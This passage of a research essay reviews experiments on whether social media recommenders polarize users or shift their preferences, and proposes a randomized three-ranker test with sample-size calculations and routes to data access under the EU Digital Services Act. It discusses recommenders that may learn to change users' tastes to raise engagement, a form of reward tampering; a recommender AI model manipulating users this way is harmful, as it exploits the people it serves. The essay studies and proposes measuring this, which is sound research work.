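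Together, the alternatives narrowed the gap between how warmly people felt toward their own party and toward the other by about 1.5 points out of 100. For comparison, Stray and colleagues report that this gap grew by an average of 0.6 points a year over recent decades. On their broader index of polarization, the effect was only 0.027 standard deviations. They found no effect on well-being, knowledge of the news or empathy for the other side, and people reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms.

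The main result pools all five alternatives, and only two of them individually had a statistically significant effect on polarization. The software worked only on desktop computers, so it left feeds on participants' phones unchanged. Responses fell from 16,823 in the first survey to 3,739 in the last, although the researchers found no sign that dropouts differed between the groups.

With the alternative rankings, people spent 0.32 minutes a day more on X, but 0.37 minutes less on Facebook and 0.20 less on Reddit. If X's usual ranking polarized people because polarized users spend more time there, a ranking that made them less polarized should have reduced the time they spent there, but it increased. This is only weak evidence against an incentive to polarize users, because the posts changed along with the users, and people may have found the new posts more interesting. The decreases on Facebook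 and Reddit are ambiguous for the same reason.

### A controlled imitation of YouTube

Researchers have the most control over what people see when they build the site themselves. In *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) recruited 8,883 people for four experiments on a site resembling YouTube. The first three tested filter bubbles, in which a recommender mostly offers more of what someone has just watched. Each participant saw a video about gun control or the minimum wage, then repeatedly picked the next one from four recommendations, for up to five videos in total. In the slanted version, three of the four recommendations took the same side as the video just watched, compared with two in the balanced version.

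Sessions lasted 23 minutes on average. The researchers surveyed people's policy views about a week before the session and again right after it, on a scale from 0 (most liberal) to 1 (most conservative). They found only two significant effects of the slanted recommendations on those views, both in the third experiment. Conservatives moved 0.03 toward the conservative end of the scale, and moderates who had started with a conservative video moved 0.05 in the same direction. The experiments were large enough to detect effects of 0.02 to 0.04 reliably, so a large immediate effect on these issues is unlikely.

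The fourth experiment tested rabbit holes, in which recommendations become more extreme over time. Participants watched a fixed sequence of videos on the minimum wage that either became more extreme or stayed at the same level. Increasing the extremity had no detectable effect on their views. The researchers analysed transcripts of YouTube's recommendations on these issues and found that the platform tended to recommend slightly more moderate videos after extreme ones.

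The slanted recommendations changed what people watched much more than they changed their opinions. Conservatives who saw slanted recommendations chose liberal videos 12 percentage points less often than those who saw balanced ones. But people choosing at random would also have shown a difference of about 12 points, because the slanted lists contained fewer liberal videos. The change in behaviour can therefore be explained without any change in preferences.

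Slanted recommendations didn't reliably increase viewing time either. In the third experiment, moderates who started with a liberal video watched for 7.3 minutes longer when the recommendations were slanted. In the first experiment, moderates who started with a conservative video watched for 4.9 minutes less.

Liu and colleagues stress that they can't rule out effects from months or years of exposure, or effects on a small group of susceptible people. Their site didn't personalize its recommendations using people's viewing histories. Many Americans already have firm opinions about gun control, so recommendations might influence opinions more on less familiar subjects.

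### Why the results differ

The studies disagree partly because they used different baselines. Hosseinmardi and colleagues compared YouTube's recommendations with what people were already watching and found the recommendations more moderate. Gauthier and colleagues compared X's ranking with a chronological feed and found that the ranking showed more conservative content. Both results could hold on the same platform. A recommender could show a far-right viewer milder videos than she would pick herself, while showing most people more political content than a chronological feed would.

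The results on affective polarization are harder to reconcile. X's own algorithm had no effect on it in seven weeks, but re-ranking by Piccardi and colleagues changed it in ten days. The University of St.Gallen, where one of Gauthier's co-authors works, suggests that opinions on current issues may change more quickly than deeper political identities. That may explain why party identification stayed the same, but it can't fully explain the results for affective polarization, since this changed in the shorter experiment. The results more likely differ because Piccardi and colleagues specifically targeted hostile posts, while switching on X's algorithm changed many things at once. A chronological feed can also contain plenty of hostility.

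Comparing the two browser experiments also suggests that effects don't accumulate steadily. At a constant rate, a change of two points in ten days would exceed 70 points in a year, which is most of the scale. Yet the effect that Stray and colleagues found after several months was slightly smaller than the one after ten days. The comparison is rough because the experiments used different rankings and samples, but it is consistent with an influence that acts quickly and then levels off.

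Other influences may work slowly, and these experiments could easily miss them. Suppose that social media feeds caused the entire long-term rise in affective polarization of 0.6 points a year, and that removing the algorithm stopped the rise immediately. After a three-month experiment, the difference would be 0.15 points. If people's scores have a standard deviation of 30 points, a simple comparison would need about 630,000 people in each group to detect that reliably. Adjusting for people's earlier answers would reduce the number, but probably not to the size of any of these studies. After ten years, the difference would be six points, three times the effect that Piccardi and colleagues found.

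A large effect would not show that a recommender had an incentive to change users. In summer 2023, posts in X's algorithmic feed averaged 13,212 likes, compared with 2,781 in the chronological feed. A ranker that only predicts reactions to each post, as Twitter's did that spring, could have ranked popular conservative activists highly and changed users' opinions as a by-product. The owner's preferences could also have influenced the ranking. The alternative rankings in the browser experiments also changed attitudes, although nobody had trained them to benefit from those changes.

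### Political attitudes and profitable tastes

Most of these experiments measure political attitudes because the public and the researchers worry about polarization. But much of the content that gets a recommender clicks and viewing time is not political. News and related content make up a small share of viewing on YouTube, according to Hosseinmardi and colleagues. Even on X, about half the posts that Gauthier and colleagues collected were not political. If a user developed a taste for football clips, or for short videos in general, the platform could gain hours of use without any change in the user's survey answers.

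Political attitudes are also probably harder to change than many tastes in entertainment, because people often treat them as part of who they are. Someone with no opinion about chess videos has less reason to resist coming to like them. So the lack of an effect on partisanship is weak evidence that a recommender does not change other preferences.

Even when political attitudes do change, the change may not increase engagement. A user whose opinion of Zelensky falls may go on reading and clicking exactly as before. Another may keep all her opinions but come to enjoy arguing about them, and start opening X every evening to do it. A survey of political attitudes would detect only the first change, although the second is more profitable for the platform.

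## Why direct evidence is missing and what a direct test would look like

Published tests of long-horizon recommenders measure engagement, and published experiments on feeds mostly measure attitudes. To find out whether training for later engagement makes a recommender change its users' preferences, researchers would have to give people on the same platform rankers with different objectives, then compare what they choose when offered the same items. None of the studies described so far does this, including those published since 2022, when Carroll and colleagues called such influence unmeasured.

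### Why companies have little reason to look

Companies have the models, logs and users to run this comparison without much trouble. But a product team tests a ranker to decide whether to launch it. Once engagement is up, keeping every group on an identical feed for another two weeks would delay the launch without helping the team decide. Companies also choose what to publish, and their papers mostly describe methods that improved a metric.

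The law may also discourage platforms from running such studies, because a regulator or plaintiff could use an internal finding that a ranker benefits from changing people. This is only an inference about motive. The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) of 2022 forbids platforms to run their interfaces in a way that manipulates users or materially impairs their ability to make free and informed decisions (Council of the European Union), though it's unclear whether this covers ranking. The largest platforms risk fines of up to 6% of worldwide annual turnover for violations (Peers, 2026, *Digital Services Act*). In the United States, Meta recently agreed to a multi-billion-dollar settlement, subject to court approval, of claims that it harmed young users (Boutopoulou, 2026, *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access*).

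Google and Facebook did not answer when a journalist asked about the issue in 2022, according to *Research Shows Recommender Systems Can Use AI To Manipulate Our Preferences*, a summary of an IEEE Spectrum article by silverjacket, a reader of the news site Slashdot. The companies' silence is weak evidence, since companies ignore many press inquiries. In their papers, engineers at Tencent and Google treated influence on preferences as a reason to plan ahead, but did not report measuring it in real users.

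### What outsiders lack

*The legal significance of independent research based on Article 40 DSA* points out that before the DSA, no law obliged large platforms to share information they wanted to withhold. Voluntary access has also shrunk. Boutopoulou notes that Twitter withdrew its free research interface in 2023 and that Meta closed CrowdTangle, a widely used transparency tool, in 2024. In September 2026, after a year's work, a British taskforce concluded that researchers still face significant barriers (Gardener 2026, *Taskforce publishes final report on improving access to social media data*).

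Working with a company only partly solves the problem, because academics may still not know what the ranking algorithm was doing during their experiment, and so can't be sure what they compared. *Research Opportunities and Challenges of the EU's Digital Services Act* (2025) describes changes to an algorithm that went undisclosed during a research collaboration on the 2020 election.

Preferences are also hard to measure even with full access, because ordinary logs record people choosing from different sets of items. The most important preference shifts may take longer than most platform tests run.

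### Three rankers

A direct test would start by randomly assigning users to three groups that differ in how their ranker learns.

- The *myopic* group gets a ranker that predicts the immediate response to each item.
- The *long-horizon* group gets a ranker trained on the immediate response plus rewards over, say, the next 30 days.
- The *cut-off* group gets the same long-horizon learner, with the same network, inputs and exploration, but its training no longer credits a recommendation with what the user does later.

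Engineers could cut the link between a recommendation and later rewards by setting the discount factor to zero, but that would also change the scale and noise of the training signal, which can affect what a network learns. They could instead shuffle the later rewards. For each recommendation, the learner would receive the user's own immediate response plus the later rewards of a randomly chosen user with a similar record at that time, regardless of what that other user saw. On average, the shuffled rewards add the same amount to the value of every item, so they can't favour one item over another.

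The cut-off group approximates the world without effects in Kasirzadeh and Evans's definition of tampering. The approximation is imperfect because a learner can still pick up later effects by accident, as Krueger and colleagues' Q-learning agent did. This would make the long-horizon group's extra shift look smaller than it is.

All three rankers should start from the same logs and then retrain nightly, each using only its own group's data. The company should freeze the ranking weights and suspend other launches for these users. Otherwise an outer loop could tune the myopic ranker for later gains, making the rankers harder to compare. The test should last at least six months so that a 30-day reward can influence training many times.

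A fourth group, given a feed that doesn't use profiling, would help show whether the myopic ranker itself shifts preferences. Peers notes that the EU's Digital Services Act already requires the largest platforms to offer such a feed, so they have a suitable comparison in Europe.

### Measuring the shift

After six months, every group gets the same feed for a few weeks, as in Google's tests of search ads. This feed must not use anything the rankers learned during the test. It should show only new items from creators nobody in the test has seen. This holds people's information fixed, as Freitas-Groff required.

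Group averages can hide large shifts. If a ranker leads half its users to watch more football and the other half to watch equally less, the group's average doesn't change. Researchers could avoid this problem by using each person's record from before the test to predict which topic the long-horizon ranker would promote to them most strongly compared with the myopic one. They would do this for people in every group, then count how often each person picks that topic from the common feed.

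Russell's claim also concerns predictability. To test it, researchers would train a new click predictor for each group on equal amounts of data from the common feed and compare the errors. The comparison has to account for how often people click. If someone clicks on 10% of items at random, the best possible prediction has an average squared error of 0.09, but at 5% the error is 0.0475. A group that had merely grown bored would therefore look much more predictable. To correct for this, researchers would measure how much each predictor improves on always predicting the group's average click rate.

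Finally, the researchers would ask people before and after the test what they want to see more or less of, and whether they are glad to have their current tastes. Comparing the answers would help show whether people welcomed a shift in their tastes, but it couldn't establish why the ranker caused it.

### Reading the results

The table shows how the main patterns would bear on the dispute.

| Shift measured in the common feed | Most likely reading |
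|---|---|
| Larger in the long-horizon group than in the other two, and shifted users bring more engagement | Shift as a means |
| Larger in the long-horizon group, but shifted users bring no more engagement | By-product of some other long-term strategy |
| Equal in the long-horizon and cut-off groups, and larger than in the myopic group | By-product of the learner's design, such as how it explores |
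| Equal in all three groups, but different from the feed without profiling | By-product of personalization |
| Equal in all four groups | No shift large enough to detect |

Even the top row leaves some doubt, because a ranker can change tastes without its recommendations depending on that change. Suppose the long-horizon ranker promotes documentaries because viewers who watch them rarely quit the app, and seeing more documentaries makes people like them more. This shift in taste appears only when training counts later behaviour, and it may raise engagement, yet the ranker would have made the same recommendations if tastes had stayed fixed. To check, engineers could train another copy on the later rewards that a model predicts for users whose tastes never change. If that copy does not promote documentaries, the original ranker's recommendations depended on the change in taste. This test is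 weaker evidence than the randomized comparison because it depends on the model's predictions being accurate.

Researchers should also examine the recommendations themselves to see whether a long-horizon ranker repeatedly shows people items they ignore and gets the clicks months later. In 2021, reallyeli proposed looking for this strategy.

### How many users it takes

The number of users needed in each group is

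n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d²

Here d is the difference between two groups, measured in standard deviations. The values 1.96 and 0.84 correspond to the usual 5% false-alarm rate and 80% detection rate. The right-hand column converts d into percentage points for a choice that about half of people make, such as picking football over cooking.

| Difference (standard deviations) | Users per group | Difference in percentage points |
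|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 1,570 | 5 |
| 0.05 | 6,280 | 2.5 |
| 0.02 | 39,200 | 1 |
| 0.01 | 157,000 | 0.5 |
| 0.005 | 628,000 | 0.25 |

An average difference of 0.01 would be tiny if every user shifted by that amount, but it could also mean that 5% of users shifted by 0.2 and the rest not at all. On a large platform, that 5% would be many people.

Comparing three groups with one another gives three chances of a false alarm. Tightening the significance threshold to compensate raises the required sample from 157,000 to about 209,000 people per group. Measuring everyone's choices before the test as well as after reduces the required sample. If the two measurements have a correlation of 0.7, the original 157,000 falls to about 80,000.

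A null result would be informative with 157,000 people in each group. If the estimated difference were zero, the 95% confidence interval would exclude any difference larger than about 0.007 standard deviations. That would limit how large an effect this learner could have had in six months, but it would not rule out slower effects or effects of a stronger learner.

Three groups of 157,000 come to 471,000 people, about 5.5% of the number in Netflix's holdout study. The survey is the hardest part because if one user in ten answers it, the company has to invite 1.57 million people per group to get the same precision.

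### Data access under the DSA

Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) is the main legal route for outside researchers to get data from platforms. It covers services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Researchers apply to a national regulator, called a Digital Services Coordinator, which vets them and then requests the data from the platform. Most applications end up with the Irish regulator, because most of the platforms have their EU base in Ireland.

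The European Commission's implementing rules, *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2050* (2025), give examples of what researchers can request. The examples include each user's history of exposure and engagement, the data a platform uses to personalize recommendations, and the results of A/B tests. The list doesn't mention training objectives, but it isn't exhaustive. Platforms should also supply documentation that helps researchers understand the data. A platform can't automatically refuse a request on commercial grounds, but it can ask for tighter security.

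Researchers can use this route to request data, but not to make a company run a new experiment, so the most useful request might be for data from an old one. If a platform once compared a long-horizon ranker with a myopic one on European users and then put both groups back on the same ranker, researchers could check whether the groups still chose differently afterwards. The groups' personalized feeds would still differ, so the fair comparison would be between their responses to any items the platform had inserted at random. The company would need to have kept the logs.

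Applications must meet strict conditions, however. The research must concern systemic risks to the EU, such as harm to elections, minors or mental well-being, so a study of how people come to like football clips might not qualify. Researchers must also show that the data are necessary and proportionate. Botero Arcila, Ramaciotti and Cabale argue in *Seeing in the dark* (2026) that this is hard for people who have never seen a platform's internal data and can't know exactly what to ask for. Platforms can also ask the regulator to amend a request that would expose trade secrets, but they must propose an alternative.

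Progress on data access has been slow. By 19 May 2026, regulators had received 49 applications, mainly about illegal content, advertising transparency and AI features, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act* (Bruns, 2026) cites a conference talk by Katrin Weller of the German research institute GESIS, who said that regulators had approved none by mid-September and that platforms' catalogues of available data were highly superficial.

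The DSA Observatory's *If at first you don't succeed* (2026) describes a team that applied for TikTok data on the day the portal opened in October 2025 and waited about 80 working days for an answer. The application failed on five of seven points, including proof of the researchers' status, commercial independence and data security. None of these three points concerns whether the data would have been useful.

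### Regulators, auditors and courts

Regulators can examine the training objective directly. Article 40 of the Digital Services Act lets them require a platform to explain the design, logic, functioning and testing of its recommender, according to the text on Hannes Snellman's *Art. 40 DSA*. Under Article 72, the European Commission can also order access to databases and algorithms, according to the law firm Freshfields. An official could ask what discount factor a ranker uses, or how many days of results a company measures before a launch. The answers would settle whether an incentive is present, though they might never become public.

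The Commission may also be best placed to get a new test run. Platforms can avoid a fine by agreeing to binding changes in their practices, and in principle such an agreement could include a randomized comparison of rankers.

The DSA also requires the largest platforms to assess their own systemic risks every year, including how the design of their recommenders affects those risks. A company could reach a conclusion about its recommenders without measuring users' preferences. Scott and Jahangir traced four topics through this year's filings from 12 services in *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (2026): the EU's guidelines on protecting minors, age checks, generative AI, and scams. They caution that the filings don't establish whether the companies are keeping users safe.

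Under the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436* (2024), independent auditors check these companies yearly and can inspect their algorithms and testing environments. But they base their criteria on the benchmarks the company uses to monitor its own compliance. An auditor could see that a ranker has a 30-day objective and still have no reason to test how it affects users' tastes. Auditors do sometimes reject a company's reasoning. Scott and Jahangir report that FTI Consulting rated Pornhub non-compliant on protecting minors for the second year in a row, after the company again refused to introduce age verification across its site.

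Courts can force companies to hand over internal documents, which might include objectives, launch criteria and unpublished experiments, but only if those documents already exist. A settlement can also end a case before much of this material becomes public. The measures in the Meta settlement that Boutopoulou mentions, such as default time limits and late-night restrictions for teenagers, limit how long people use the apps but don't restrict what the rankers learn from. In Europe, according to Peers, courts have not yet clarified whether individuals can sue platforms for breaching the DSA.

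### Tests without the platform's help

Researchers can run a test without a platform's permission by ranking posts themselves, either in a browser extension or in an independent feed on a network that lets users choose one. Stray and colleagues have shown that outsiders can run a browser experiment for six months. Their tool changed only the output of each platform's ranker, but a similar one could run the three learners described above on the posts a platform supplies. The researchers would then know the learners' objectives exactly because they had set them.

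Scale is the main obstacle. If the 9,386 people in that experiment had been divided among three rankers, with no one dropping out, the smallest difference the researchers could have reliably detected would have been about 0.07 standard deviations, seven times the target above. A ranker serving a few thousand people would also have far less data from which to learn that changing their preferences increases its reward, so a null result would be weak evidence about a ranker trained on hundreds of millions of users. A positive result would be more informative, because it would show that a recommender can learn to increase its reward by changing real people's preferences, which the simulations could not establish. It would not show whether any company's recommender has done so.
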